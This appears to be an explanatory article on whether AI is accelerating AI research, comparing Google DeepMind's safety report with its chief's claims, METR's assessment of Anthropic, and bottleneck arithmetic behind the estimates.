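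Each side is right about some effects. Better medical care for a whole country depends on the slowest hospitals as well as the fastest, and Narayanan and Kapoor's history is a good guide to that. A new weapon, a cyberattack or a better AI model may need only one determined organisation. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies themselves, which face few rules and already know how to use AI.

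### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

AI companies are therefore a good place to look for bottlenecks, though experts disagree about what to expect there. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign of rapid acceleration ahead, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

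Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at the company. AI was taking over some parts of the work, it found, but people remained involved. By then AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

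This is what the bottleneck formula would lead us to expect if writing code was never most of the work. Suppose that it took a fifth of researchers' time and that AI made it ten times faster. The whole process would speed up by

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/10), or about 1.22

A gain of 22% would be easy to miss in a measure of progress that goes up and down for other reasons. The researchers would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results meant.

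A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug newer AI systems, which is much less than a machine improving itself alone.

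The two accounts may both be true. AI research tends to get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If progress would otherwise have slowed to 80% of its former pace, and AI made it 25% faster, the pace would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress had not accelerated. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent months in mind. The incentives behind the two statements also differed, since a safety report that found rapid acceleration might have obliged the company to add safeguards, while an executive has good reason to advertise progress.

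Anthropic seems to have had a larger gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusual access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

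Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and computing power grow in proportion, labour accounts for only 55% of the extra progress, which would reduce METR's 80% to about 44%. Doubling the rate of progress would take twice as much of both, or about 3.5 times as much labour if the company could not get more computing power. Tadepalli therefore favours regulation that limits how much computing power AI companies can use for research.
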